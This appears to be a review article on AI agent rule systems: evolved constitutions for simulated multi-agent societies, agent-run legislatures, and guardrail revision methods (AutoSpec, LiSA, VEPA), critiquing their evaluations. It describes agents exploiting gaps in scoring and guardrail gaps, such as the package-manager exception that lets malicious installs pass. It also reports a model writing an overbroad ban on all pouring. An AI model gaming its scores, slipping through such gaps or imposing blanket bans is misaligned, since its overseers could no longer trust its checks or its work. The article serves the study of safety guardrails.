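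Suppose a constitution requires one agent to gather stone and hand all of it to a teammate beside the market. The gatherer never deposits anything, so the Overseer eliminates it at turn 10, and another agent takes over the job. If this arrangement speeds up the building, stability rises, and the search would select this constitution over one that divides the work and the risk among the agents.

Each attack or theft lowers the society's score by 0.02, which the society can offset by raising productivity 4 percentage points, or about 12 units of material. A killing that leaves one fewer survivor lowers the score by another 0.05. The conflict penalty reaches its maximum at the tenth attack or theft, so further thefts don't lower the score. Threats and lies never lower it, because the penalty counts only attacks and thefts.

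Agents under the evolved constitution committed no attacks or thefts in the reported runs, but the published averages can't show whether some agents kept their places at the expense of others.

To check the weights in the formula, Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations, and the evolved constitution beat HHH every time. It had higher productivity and the same survival and conflict, so it wins whenever productivity has any positive weight. A more informative check would change what the score measures, for example by adding the deposits of the worst-off agent.

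In the original paper, a score of zero was supposed to mean complete societal failure, but extinct societies scored well above zero in a later experiment by an overlapping group. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) extended the grid world to 80 turns, and no agent was alive at the end of any run. Societies under almost the same seven rules still averaged 0.458 because they had finished 92% of the building work.

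### Other worlds and a hostile team

The original experiments used one model and one world. Niranjani and colleagues used the same model in two more worlds and ran a new search for rules in each. The evolved rules did no better than having no rules in a trading game. They did much better than no rules in a public goods game, but no longer did so after the payoffs changed.

In the public goods game, each of six players gets 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 15 tokens. But players get back only a quarter of each token they contribute, so each earns more by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. Players can also spend a token to take 3 tokens from someone else. The evolved rules require players to contribute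 all 10 tokens every round and to punish anyone who gave less.

Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved rules. They compared these with no rules and with rules that the agents voted on during the game. The table gives average stability over 10 runs:

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
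| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, players who contribute everything turn 10 tokens into 7.5. The evolved rules still require full contribution, and these rules drop from best to worst. They clearly overfit the games used in the search. The pool grew in all of those games, so the rules contain no condition such as "if the pool grows".

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the evolved grid-world constitution against a hostile team. They used a larger grid, removed the Overseer and hid which team each agent belonged to. Over 30 generations of search, the hostile team's constitutions never outscored the original one. But a 20-line program that walked up to the nearest opponent and attacked killed every agent on the cooperative team by turn 8. The search had missed an easy attack, so holding out against evolved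 opponents is weak evidence of safety.

In the same experiments, the team's behavior depended heavily on what the search scored. When the search scored the hostile team only on its own success, that team mostly learned to build. Attacking became worthwhile once the score subtracted the opponents' success. The conflict term had also changed to count only aggression within a team, so killing opponents carried no penalty.

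Noise in the tests also affected the results. When the researchers rewarded the hostile team only for ruining its opponents, its constitutions got worse in later generations if they tested each candidate in two runs, but stayed effective with five. The search that produced the original constitution also used two runs per candidate.

### When the agents make the rules

Agents can also propose rules themselves, or bring disputes to a separate legislature. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a company and three workers over four months. When the company cut wages or safety spending, workers could sue, strike or protest. A language model acting as the legislature periodically reviewed the lawsuits and wrote, changed or repealed laws.

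The workers' welfare averaged 67.5 with this legislature and 58.8 without any law. With six runs per setting and standard deviations of 7.2 and 11.8, the difference could be due to chance. Whenever a law closed one loophole, the company moved to a form of exploitation that no law covered yet. A legislature that works only from lawsuits can respond to each new form only after it has harmed someone.

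In a corrupt version of the simulation, rulings and laws that favored workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favor. Workers then filed about half as many lawsuits, while the company went from filing 0.8 per run to 4.3. The legislature's evidence therefore shifted toward the company's complaints.

For the voted rules in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, each agent could propose up to two amendments every 10 turns, and a majority vote decided whether to adopt them. Across 30 runs in the three worlds, no agent proposed that agents punish each other at their own expense. In 29 runs, they adopted penalties that agents would not administer themselves, such as automatic deductions, but the simulation could not carry these out.

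The paper attributes this to a reluctance to punish fellow members. That may be right, but the agents may instead have assumed that the game would enforce the rules they passed. It is also unclear how much the evolved punishment rule helped. The conflict measure for the public goods game, which counts tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every run. The threat of punishment may have kept players contributing, or the instruction to contribute 10 tokens may have been enough.

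In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery and could propose laws as Python code. A program tested each law on a copy of the game, the agents voted, and the game enforced every law that passed. Rehm ran eight models five times each. When fish were plentiful, 75% of communities that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those that could not, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When there were too few fish for five agents, lawmaking made almost no difference. The rates were 2.5% with it and 0% without it.

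Many of the proposed laws would have exiled a member so that the others could eat, but agents rarely passed them. In a separate test, Rehm put versions of one exile law to a vote. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be exiled, and 55% of the time when the exile would happen only in a later round and the preview did not show it.

Rehm's main score counts a run as a success if no agent starves, even if some are exiled. Two changes each raised the success rate under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs). One let the models reason at length before acting, and in all 11 of its successes the community got rid of members. The other gave the community a stocked treasury, and 10 of its 11 successes kept all five agents.

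## AutoSpec: revising safety rules from labelled traces

IRON and the constitution search both learn by running a system many times. Someone who operates a deployed agent often has existing safety rules and stored traces that people have labeled safe or unsafe to work with instead. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that uses these labels to revise the rules. Research on norms had already studied the underlying problem and found it hard.

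### Separating good traces from bad ones

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem for norms with three parts: a condition that switches the norm on, a state that it forbids or requires, and a deadline that switches it off. In an example from *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022), a car that enters the second kilometer of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

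The synthesis problem is to take a set of traces labeled good or bad and find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates. The minimal revision problem is to reach such a norm by making at most a given number of changes to an existing one. Limiting the changes matters when people already accept the existing norm and would rather not learn a new one.

Sometimes no norm of this kind exists. Suppose that in a good trace an agent pays an invoice, logs the payment and finishes, while in a bad trace it pays twice before logging. If the two payment steps look identical, the good trace violates every norm that the bad trace violates, because the norm can refer to what happens after a payment but not to the number of payments.

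Even when a suitable norm exists, finding it can take an extremely long time. Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that synthesis and minimal revision are both NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed norm against the traces, but no known algorithm can find a suitable one quickly in every case. Such an algorithm would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades.

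The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a set of traces. In 3SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every statement in a list holds. Each statement has three parts, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The proof creates two states for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and adds traces that force the norm's deadline to include exactly one of them. Each statement becomes a good trace in which the condition comes first, then the states for the statement's three parts, then the forbidden state. The norm has to expire before the forbidden state, so the deadline must include at least one of the three states in between. Finding the norm therefore solves the puzzle. Minimal revision is just as hard, because it becomes the same problem as synthesis when enough changes are allowed.

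This result is about the worst case, and many real sets of traces may be easy, but a practical program can't rely on that. Such programs usually search heuristically, trying promising changes first and accepting a norm that still gets some traces wrong. A 2022 heuristic program by Dell'Anna and colleagues makes parts of a norm more or less specific and keeps the most accurate version. On simulated highway traffic, it raised the average accuracy of 100 randomly generated norms from 54% to 78%.

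### The rules AutoSpec works with

AutoSpec's rules consist of predicates. A predicate is a small program that answers a yes-or-no question about one event in a trace. For instance, `destructive_os_inst` checks whether a command is destructive, as `rm -rf` is. A rule combines predicates into a logical formula, such as:

destructive_os_inst ∧ ¬is_temp_file

∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ∨ means "or". This rule fires when a command is destructive and its target is not a temporary file. AutoSpec classifies a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events.

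AutoSpec takes its predicates and initial rules from AgentSpec, a rule language for guardrails (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025, *AGENTSPEC*). An AgentSpec rule specifies the kind of event that triggers it, the predicates to check, and the response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. AutoSpec changes only the predicates to check.

AutoSpec has 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent. Even 16 yes-or-no answers can combine in 65,536 ways, and a set of rules could in principle flag any selection of these combinations.

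### How AutoSpec revises a rule

The search follows a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One part of a program proposes a solution, another looks for a case where it fails, and the failure guides the next proposal. In AutoSpec, the failures are traces on which the rules disagree with the human labels. Each iteration has four steps:

1. AutoSpec applies the current rules to the labeled traces and collects the missed cases and false alarms.
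2. It looks for predicates that distinguish the missed cases from the false alarms.
3. It uses these predicates to generate candidate edits, some of which combine several changes.
4. It scores every candidate on the labeled traces and adopts the best one if it beats the current rules.

The second step uses inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with birds. Given the rule that all birds fly and an example of a penguin that does not, an ILP program can add the condition "not a penguin".

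One study used inductive logic programming (ILP) to revise the norms of a file-sharing system. A designer supplied a trace and the outcomes it should have, and the program searched for the fewest changes that would produce them. The designer had listed only some of the violations that should not occur, so the program first proposed deleting a mistyped condition instead of correcting it, which created violations at every step. With a fuller list, the program corrected the typing error, exempted VIP users from a restriction, and added a missing rule about misuse. The designer made the final choice among the program's proposals, whereas AutoSpec chooses by score.

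AutoSpec asks an existing ILP program, ILASP, for the simplest combination of predicates that holds in every missed case and in none of the false alarms. It does not adopt the answer as a rule. It takes the predicates that appear in it and applies four edit operators:

| Operator | Change to the rules | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | adds a condition that must also hold | fewer false alarms |
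| AddException | adds a condition that must not hold | fewer false alarms |
| AddDisjunct | adds a separate rule | fewer missed cases |
| Relax | removes a condition | fewer missed cases |

AutoSpec ranks the candidates by F1, breaking ties by higher precision, then by fewer unresolved counterexamples, and then by fewer rules. It stops when it reaches a target score, runs out of iterations or finds no improvement. It may therefore miss a better set of rules if reaching it requires first accepting a worse one.

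Ma and colleagues expect that in deployment the labels will come from users and reviewers, for example when they approve or reject an action the agent asks about. AutoSpec treats every label as correct, so if users reject a safe action because it is unhelpful, or approve a risky one out of habit, it would revise the rules to match those labels.

### The network-call example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with 10 unsafe and 15 safe scripts. The initial rule, `net_call`, flags every network call.

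In the first iteration, AutoSpec finds nine false alarms on scripts that use a package manager, a tool for downloading and installing software. ILP picks out the predicate `is_pkg_mgr`, and AutoSpec adds it as an exception:

net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr

In the second iteration, one missed case remains. A script steals credentials but reaches the network by starting another program, so `net_call` does not fire. ILP finds that this script reads credentials (`rd_cred`) and contacts an external host (`ext_host`). AutoSpec adds a second branch:

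(net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr) ∨ (rd_cred ∧ ext_host)

The paper gives a precision of 0.75 after the first iteration. The other numbers in this table follow from that figure and the counts above, if the exception removes all nine false alarms and the new branch adds none.

| Rules | Unsafe scripts caught | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 9 | 1 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
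| After iteration 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| After iteration 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

So AutoSpec stops with three false alarms unresolved, a fifth of the safe scripts.

The exception for package managers also creates a gap. A script that installs malicious software through a package manager would no longer trigger the network rule, and the second branch would catch it only if the script also read credentials. Untrusted installation is one of the risk categories in the benchmark that Ma and colleagues use for their code tests.

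Another problem is that the second branch would miss the script it was written for. A rule fires only if all its predicates hold for the same event, but in the paper's detailed version of this example, the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another. The branch would work if a single command did both. Ma and colleagues themselves cite reading credentials and then calling an outside service as a danger that emerges only from the combination. They point out that a predicate can take history into account, so `rd_cred` could mean "has read credentials earlier in this session", but then a person has to anticipate the sequence when writing the predicate.

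### What the tests found

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. They compared it with the original expert rules, a language model that classified traces after seeing five examples of each kind, AutoSpec without ILP, and a random search through possible edits.

| Method | Code: F1 | Code: missed cases / false alarms | Household: F1 | Household: missed cases / false alarms |
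|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 1 / 31 | 0.493 | 35 / 0 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 12 / 0 | 0.881 | 4 / 9 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 0.480 | 26 / 0 | 0.667 | 26 / 0 |
| Random search | 0.692 | 1 / 32 | 0.493 | 35 / 0 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0 / 2 | 0.933 | 3 / 4 |

The expert code rules flagged too much, and the expert household rules flagged too little. AutoSpec corrected both, taking about 20 seconds on a laptop for the code rules and 12 seconds for the household rules.

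According to the paper, these are held-out scores, but the household test must have included traces that AutoSpec had already used. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe traces in that test and had a recall of 0.327, so the test contained 35 / (1 − 0.327) = 52 unsafe traces. Every other household row also gives 52, which is the number of unsafe household traces in the whole dataset. If all 52 had been held out, AutoSpec would have had no unsafe traces to learn from and could not have found any missed cases to repair.

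In the code results, the four other methods' scores imply 38 unsafe traces, but AutoSpec's precision of 0.960 with two false alarms implies that it caught 48. Ma and colleagues apparently did not score AutoSpec on the same traces as the other methods. With 38 unsafe traces, its F1 would have been 0.974, which is still far ahead.

The paper also reports AutoSpec's F1 on the traces used for revision, and those scores are identical to the headline results, 0.980 and 0.933. The simplest explanation is that the headline results were measured on traces AutoSpec had already seen.

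It is also hard to tell how much ILP contributes. Without it, the revised code rules had an F1 of 0.480, well below the 0.698 of the unrevised rules. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but they report the same precision (1.0) and recall (0.316) on the traces used for revision as on the supposed held-out test, so there was no drop for overfitting to explain. The paper's claim that ILP raises F1 up to 4.8 times comes from another code experiment (0.980 against 0.203), which started from a rule that never fired. The best evidence that ILP helps is probably the household version of that experiment, which started from the expert rules. There, ILP raised the final F1 from 0.758 to 0.933.

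The choice of traces made the task easier in some respects. Ma and colleagues generated the safe code traces with a language model, which they told to imitate the unsafe categories without triggering the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from those predicates, so real work may be harder to distinguish from harmful behavior. The household baseline also looks unusually weak. When Wang and colleagues tested their own household rules on tasks from the same benchmark, the rules stopped every hazardous task. In the AutoSpec test, the expert rules missed two thirds of the unsafe traces, perhaps because Ma and colleagues labeled different behavior as unsafe, such as approaching a danger zone without precautions. If so, part of the gain comes from adapting the rules to a new definition of "unsafe". AutoSpec is meant to do that, but the comparison doesn't show that it outperforms experts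 using the same definition.

Choosing rules by F1 can also favor a set that misses more hazards. Suppose a different set of household rules caught all 52 unsafe traces but raised eight false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.929, and AutoSpec would keep its own rules, which miss three hazards and raise four false alarms. Someone worried about fires might well choose the other set. AutoSpec's precision would also be much lower on a working robot, because half of the household traces were unsafe and real hazards should be far rarer.

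### New tasks and new users

A separate transfer test provides better evidence of how AutoSpec performs on unfamiliar traces. Ma and colleagues randomly split each dataset, revised the rules on 70% of the traces, and tested them on the other 30%. The F1 on the new traces was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household robots, lower than the headline scores but still good.

The household result comes from only about 30 traces. Its precision of 0.800 and recall of 0.889 most likely mean that the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and raised false alarms on four of 12 safe ones. A robot that stopped during a third of its safe tasks would annoy its users. The F1 is also lower than the language-model classifier's 0.881 in the main test, although the two scores come from different sets of traces.

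A random split is a fairly easy test because both parts come from the same source. In highway experiments by Dell'Anna and colleagues, the revised norms were 78% accurate both on the traces used for revision and on a random quarter held back from it. On fresh traffic, simulated with no norm in force, their accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 50% for the original norms. Testing on the random split had not revealed that most of the improvement would disappear.

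Ma and colleagues argue that rules must evolve because models, tools and prompts change, but the transfer test changes none of these. A more relevant test would revise the rules using traces from one agent, then apply the revised rules to a newer model with additional tools.

Ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems, also compared AutoSpec's rules with the classifier's explanations. For each of four scenarios, they saw a trace, the correct label, and each method's reason for its decision. They rated the rules easier to understand (4.97 against 3.45 on a scale of 1 to 5), easier to modify (4.83 against 2.73), and more trustworthy for use in production (4.80 against 2.77).

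The large gap on modification makes sense. If a rule raises a false alarm, an engineer can see which predicate fired and add an exception, while changing a classifier's prompt could affect unrelated cases. But the study measured opinions about rules whose correct answers the participants already knew. Participants didn't have to spot a bad rule, predict what a rule would do on a new trace, or make an edit and test it. A reviewer who finds the package-manager exception clear could still overlook the malicious installations it lets through.

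### Dangers without a predicate

Like IRON, AutoSpec can only combine terms that someone has supplied. If every predicate has the same value for two events, no rule can distinguish them, even with more labels or a better search.

The photo deletion from the first section is an example. The predicates the paper prints can identify a destructive command, a system file or a temporary file, but none checks whether a folder contains something the user did not ask to delete. With only these predicates, AutoSpec might be unable to distinguish deleting a folder of family photos from deleting one of generated images that nobody needs. It would then have to flag both or neither, depending on how many examples of each were in the data.

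Dell'Anna and colleagues found the same limit in their work on highway traffic. They labeled a trip good if it was reasonably fast and the vehicle's emissions stayed low, but some of their norms could refer only to speed. Emissions also depend on acceleration, so even the best speed limit would misclassify some trips. A larger vocabulary helps, but in the file-sharing work by Corapi and colleagues it also slowed the search. The designer had to decide which terms the program could use, and having fewer terms could leave it with only a partial solution.

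Ma and colleagues suggest treating the counterexamples that remain at the end as a sign of where a new predicate would help. This is useful because it gives an engineer specific traces to examine, but a remaining trace may instead have a wrong label, or the search may have stopped too early. A predicate can also be missing when no counterexamples remain. With up to 24 predicates and only a few hundred examples, the search may find a combination that separates the cases by accident. And a danger that nobody has labeled unsafe never becomes a counterexample.

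A language model could write the missing predicates. Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1, giving it a tenth of the benchmark's risky cases as examples. Its rules flagged 87% of the remaining risky code. Some of the failures were in the predicates. The model sometimes wrote a check for critical configuration files that recognized only the files named in its instructions or examples. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, which would also stop a robot from watering a houseplant.

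## LiSA and VEPA: guardrails that learn from reported mistakes

AutoSpec (Ma and colleagues) needs expert rules and a finished set of labeled traces. An organization that has just deployed an agent may have neither, but it receives users' objections to its guardrail's decisions a few at a time. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presented a guardrail that turns these objections into policies written in English. Five months later, in October, *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) replaced the English policies with rules that a program can execute and check. Several Google researchers worked on both.

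A few reports can easily mislead a guardrail, so LiSA and VEPA both draft rules freely but use an evidence gate to decide which ones may influence decisions. The gate is meant to keep a single mistaken user from changing how the guardrail treats everyone else, without requiring so much evidence that the guardrail keeps repeating mistakes people have already pointed out.

### How LiSA turns corrections into policies

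LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation) adds a memory to an existing guardrail, a small language model that allows or refuses each action. LiSA never retrains the guardrail. During the day, the guardrail makes decisions and collects corrections, each with a case and the decision a user says was right. At the end of the day, a stronger model reads the new corrections and drafts up to three broad policies. One policy from the experiments lets people in confidential jobs share general or public information, such as event schedules, as long as they reveal nothing protected. LiSA then merges policies with similar meanings.

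A broad policy can cover cases that need opposite decisions. For example, coworkers may share information for routine coordination, but usually not a client's insurance details. LiSA therefore searches past cases for groups that are similar in content but have different correct decisions. For each group, it fills in a template to produce narrower local rules, which list the features that distinguish the cases that need different decisions. In one group, someone told others about an event a friend had attended. This tended to be acceptable if the event was a public lecture and unacceptable if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs.

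Local rules can help most where a broad policy covers many cases and is often wrong. If the policy covers a share p of all cases, and a share m of those need the opposite decision, splitting it can correct at most p × m of all cases. A policy that covers 20% of cases and is wrong for 30% of them leaves room for a 6-point improvement. One that covers 40% and is wrong for 2% leaves room for less than 1 point, so it makes sense to start by refining the first policy.

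When a new case arrives, LiSA looks up at most two broad policies and two local rules that resemble it. It adds them to the guardrail's prompt, along with up to five similar past cases, and tells the model to check whether each item applies. The model can therefore disregard the policies. If LiSA finds no usable policy or local rule, the guardrail decides as it did before.

Only broad policies have to pass the evidence gate. Local rules come from groups of cases with contradictory labels, so a gate that penalizes contradictions would suppress most local rules.

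### The mathematics of the gate

LiSA estimates how low a policy's true accuracy could plausibly be. This distinguishes a policy that has been right once from one that has been right 50 times, even though neither has ever been wrong.

Let θ be the probability that the policy gives the right decision on a new case. Before any reports arrive, LiSA treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If s reports then support the policy and c contradict it, the probability of that record is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶜ. Combining this with the starting assumption gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, which describes how plausible each value of θ now is.

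The gate uses a low quantile of this distribution. With no contradictions, the probability that θ is below some value x is x^(s+1). Setting this equal to a chosen probability δ and solving for x gives:

confidence = δ^(1/(s+1))

The table shows the result for δ = 10% and for the stricter δ = 5%, which Kim and colleagues used.

| Supporting reports, no contradictions | Lower 10% quantile | Lower 5% quantile |
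|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

In the experiments, a policy had to reach a threshold of 0.55, which takes five supporting reports with no contradictions. One contradiction raises the requirement to seven supporting reports, and five contradictions raise it to about 15.

Kim and colleagues prove that the expected error rate of a policy that passes is at most (1 − threshold) + δ. With their settings, this bound is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, which is no better than chance. The estimated error rate for a particular policy can be much lower. With five supporting reports and no contradictions, it is 1/7, or about 14%.

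These calculations treat each report as an independent test of the policy. But when LiSA drafts a policy, it counts as support every correction from that day that recommended the same decision, whatever the correction was about. Suppose users report nine mistakes in one day, and in eight of them the guardrail should have allowed the action. Any permissive policy drafted that evening starts with eight supporting reports and one contradicting report. It passes the gate immediately, even if only one of the nine reports concerned its subject.

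LiSA also adds up the counts when it merges similar policies, so it can count the same report more than once. The policy on sharing public information had 170 supporting reports and two contradictions. But each privacy simulation had only 500 cases, and users reported only mistakes. At the unadapted guardrail's average score, they would have had roughly 90 mistakes to report. The confidence of 0.964 that LiSA calculated for this policy is therefore probably too high.

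### LiSA in a simulated deployment

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two sets of privacy cases and one set of harmful agent tasks. The privacy simulations lasted 10 days with 50 cases a day, and the harmful-task simulation five days with 60 cases a day. After each day, they tested the updated guardrail on held-out cases from different scenarios and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for refusals and allowed actions.

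To imitate unreliable users, they also flipped 10% or 20% of the reported labels at random. The table gives the average final score over the three datasets:

| Guardrail | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad policies only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

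Broad policies help a lot when the reports are right, but one wrong report can become a policy that affects many later decisions. A wrongly labeled past case affects only cases that resemble it.

With correct labels, the gate makes almost no difference to the average. LiSA scores 0.959 without it and 0.931 without local rules, so most of its advantage over broad policies alone comes from the local rules. But when 20% of labels are wrong, LiSA scores 0.854 with no gate, 0.883 with a gate based on raw accuracy, and 0.917 with the Beta gate. Raw accuracy does worse than the Beta gate because a policy with a single supporting report scores 100%. Each version was run only five times, with standard deviations of 0.025 to 0.044, so the Beta gate's advantage over raw accuracy is less certain than its advantage over no gate.

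The flipped labels were also an odd kind of error, because a simple check could have caught all of them. Every report in the simulation was about a wrong decision, and there were only two possible decisions, so flipping the label produced a report that objected to a decision and then gave that same decision as the correction. Real users are more likely to err by objecting to a correct decision, and the simulation contained no such reports.

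The final score also depends on the quality of the drafting model. When Kim and colleagues had the small guardrail model write the policies itself, the score with correct labels fell from 0.962 to 0.915.

### VEPA's executable rules

Two of LiSA's policies may contradict each other without anyone noticing until both appear in the prompt for the same case, and the model may then resolve the contradiction differently from one case to the next. VEPA (Verified Evolving Policy for Agent Guardrails) avoids this by limiting what a rule can express.

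VEPA first converts each action into a typed event, a form with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each part contains fields that accept only values from a fixed list, such as "public" or "confidential" for the sensitivity of data. A language model fills in the form and enters "unknown" for anything it can't determine from the trace.

A rule consists of conditions on these fields and a decision. It fires when an event meets all the conditions. One example from the paper is:

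data.sensitivity = confidential ∧ recipient.affiliation = external → refuse

If no active rule fires, VEPA abstains, and a language model can decide instead. The model cannot overrule an active rule, so VEPA's rules are binding where they apply, unlike LiSA's policies.

### A conflict between two rules

Nguyen and colleagues define two rules as conflicting if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible event meets the conditions of both, even if no such event has happened yet.

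Suppose VEPA already has the rule about confidential data, and a user complains that it blocked an email that a manager had approved. A language model might propose this second rule:

action.type = send_email ∧ authorization.status = approved → allow

The verifier, an ordinary program, checks whether any combination of values satisfies both rules:

| Field | Refusal rule accepts | Permission rule accepts | Value that satisfies both |
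|---|---|---|---|
| data.sensitivity | confidential | anything | confidential |
| recipient.affiliation | external | anything | external |
| action.type | anything | send_email | send_email |
| authorization.status | anything | approved | approved |

Every field has a value that satisfies both rules, so the rules conflict. The last column describes an event that proves this, an approved email that sends confidential data outside the organization. Nguyen and colleagues call such an event a witness. The verifier rejects the proposal and returns the witness to the language model, which can use it to write a better proposal.

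The model could remove the conflict in at least two ways. It could limit the permission to internal recipients, and VEPA would then refuse the email in the witness. Or it could limit the refusal to emails that nobody has approved, and VEPA would then allow the email. The verifier would accept either version, because it can check whether the rules contradict each other but not whether an approved email with confidential data should go out. Deciding that requires labeled events, and there may be none for this combination.

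A rule can also allow too much when information is missing. Suppose the model limits the permission to recipients whose affiliation is "not external". VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value distinct from "external", so the rule would allow an approved email to a recipient whose affiliation is unknown. The rule has to exclude "unknown" explicitly. Nguyen and colleagues warn the drafting model about this in its instructions, but if the model ignores the warning, its rule can still pass the conflict check.

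### Repairing mistakes without breaking correct decisions

A new rule can be free of conflicts and still make the guardrail worse. Nguyen and colleagues define regression by comparing the old and new sets of rules on labeled events that the old set decided correctly. If G(e) is the old set's decision on event e, G′(e) is the new set's decision, and y is the correct decision, then the new set regresses on e when:

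G(e) = y and G′(e) ≠ y

Abstaining counts as a different decision. Deleting a rule that worked therefore causes a regression even if no other rule replaces it.

VEPA never accepts a conflict, but it does accept some regression in exchange for repairing other mistakes. In each update it examines up to 30 candidate sets of rules, as follows:

1. It picks one of the best sets so far, favoring sets whose decisions differ from those of the others.
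2. It shows a language model that set, along with events it gets wrong, events it gets right, and witnesses from rejected proposals. The model drafts a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
3. The verifier rejects the patched set if a rule is malformed or two rules conflict.
4. VEPA scores the surviving set on how many mistakes it repairs and how many correct decisions it preserves.

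VEPA stores every valid set, and it counts a set among the best if no other set is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The best sets form a Pareto frontier, which lets the search keep both a cautious set and a more ambitious one without deciding early which is better.

At the end, VEPA selects the set whose lower score is highest. Here are three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Repair score | Preservation score | Lower score |
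|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

VEPA would select B, but its selection does not account for how many events each score represents. If there are 20 mistakes to repair and 1,000 correct decisions to preserve, and the scores are treated as simple proportions, B repairs 16 mistakes and breaks 150 correct decisions. C repairs 10 mistakes and breaks 10 correct decisions, so most people would choose C.

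The measured regression was much milder than in this example. In VEPA's main test, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong with VEPA, compared with 8.5% with LiSA.

### When a rule becomes active

After a set of rules passes the verifier, VEPA activates each rule separately, and only once that rule has enough evidence. This activation gate resembles LiSA's but estimates the rule's error rate instead of its accuracy. After s supporting and c contradicting labels, the distribution of the error rate is Beta(1 + c, 1 + s). VEPA activates the rule if the median of this distribution is at most 5%.

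With s supporting labels and no contradictions, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s+1)). This is 5.2% after 12 supporting labels and 4.8% after 13, so a rule needs 13 to get below 5%. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. If later contradictions push the median above 5%, VEPA deactivates the rule but keeps it on file.

This is much stricter than LiSA's five reports, but it still leaves considerable doubt, because a median of 5% means that the true error rate is as likely to be above 5% as below it. Being 95% sure that the error rate is no higher than 5% would require 58 supporting labels and no contradicting ones. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could become active while labels were still scarce.

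VEPA counts evidence more carefully than LiSA. It runs each new or changed rule on all the labeled events so far and counts only those that meet the rule's conditions. However, these include the events that prompted the language model to write the rule. If the model writes a rule to fit 13 past mistakes, the rule can have its 13 supporting labels before it is tested on any new events. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the evidence look better than it is. They suggest setting aside some past events for counting evidence, or counting only labels that arrive after the rule exists. Either change would slow activation and leave more events without a rule.

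### What VEPA's tests found

Nguyen and colleagues replayed recorded agent behavior from three benchmarks with 3,293 events in total. In each round, a guardrail made decisions about a batch of new events, then received the correct labels for a random half of them and updated itself. These labels also confirmed the guardrail's correct decisions, which LiSA's simulated users did not do.

In the main test, they mixed the three benchmarks into one stream of 10 rounds. They compared VEPA with LiSA, with a guardrail that maintains a safety checklist (AGrail), and with two older programs that learn rules without a language model (RIPPER and Hoeffding Tree):

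| Method | Final macro-F1 | Correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

The F1 scores count only events that VEPA's active rules covered. All the methods were scored on the same events, but VEPA's rules determined which ones, and VEPA activates rules only where it already has consistent evidence. On the separate benchmarks, the rules eventually covered about 80%, 89% and 88% of new events. VEPA's lead over the next best method was 0.02 on one benchmark and 0.09 on another.

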